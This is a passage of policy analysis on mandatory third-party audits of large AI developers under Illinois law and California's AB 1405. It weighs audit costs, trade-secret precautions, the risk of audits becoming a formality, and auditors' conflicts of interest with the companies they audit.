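Cost is the easiest objection to assess. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an early version of the auditor registry would cost the government $5 million to $10 million a year. Illinois charges its administrative costs to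 the large developers. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger problem than money, since a law can require an audit before enough people know how to do one.

Companies also fear leaks of trade secrets, and a leak of weights or virology tests could endanger the public. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and redact the published report. These precautions address much of this concern, but they also make concealment harder to detect, because an auditor who can't take anything away may be unable to prove a year later that the model has changed. Letting auditors keep hashes of the model's weights would help.

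A compulsory audit can become a formality. Much of the Illinois audit checks whether the developer followed a framework it wrote itself, so a developer can comply more easily by writing an undemanding one. Fathom proposes a single public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, with licensed verifiers competing over how to test for it. The government would revoke the licences of verifiers whose work fails in practice. This suits frequent, visible failures, but a hidden virology capability might do no harm for years before causing a catastrophe, and a careless verifier could keep its licence in the meantime. Fathom wants the bill to give the government more power to make companies close gaps early.

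The remaining worry is that auditors will come to serve the companies they audit. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another one next year. Auditors may also hope for a job at the company. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred them from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The version that became law, according to its official summary, bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore join a developer within days of approving its claims, unless the law's broader ban on conflicts of interest prevented it.
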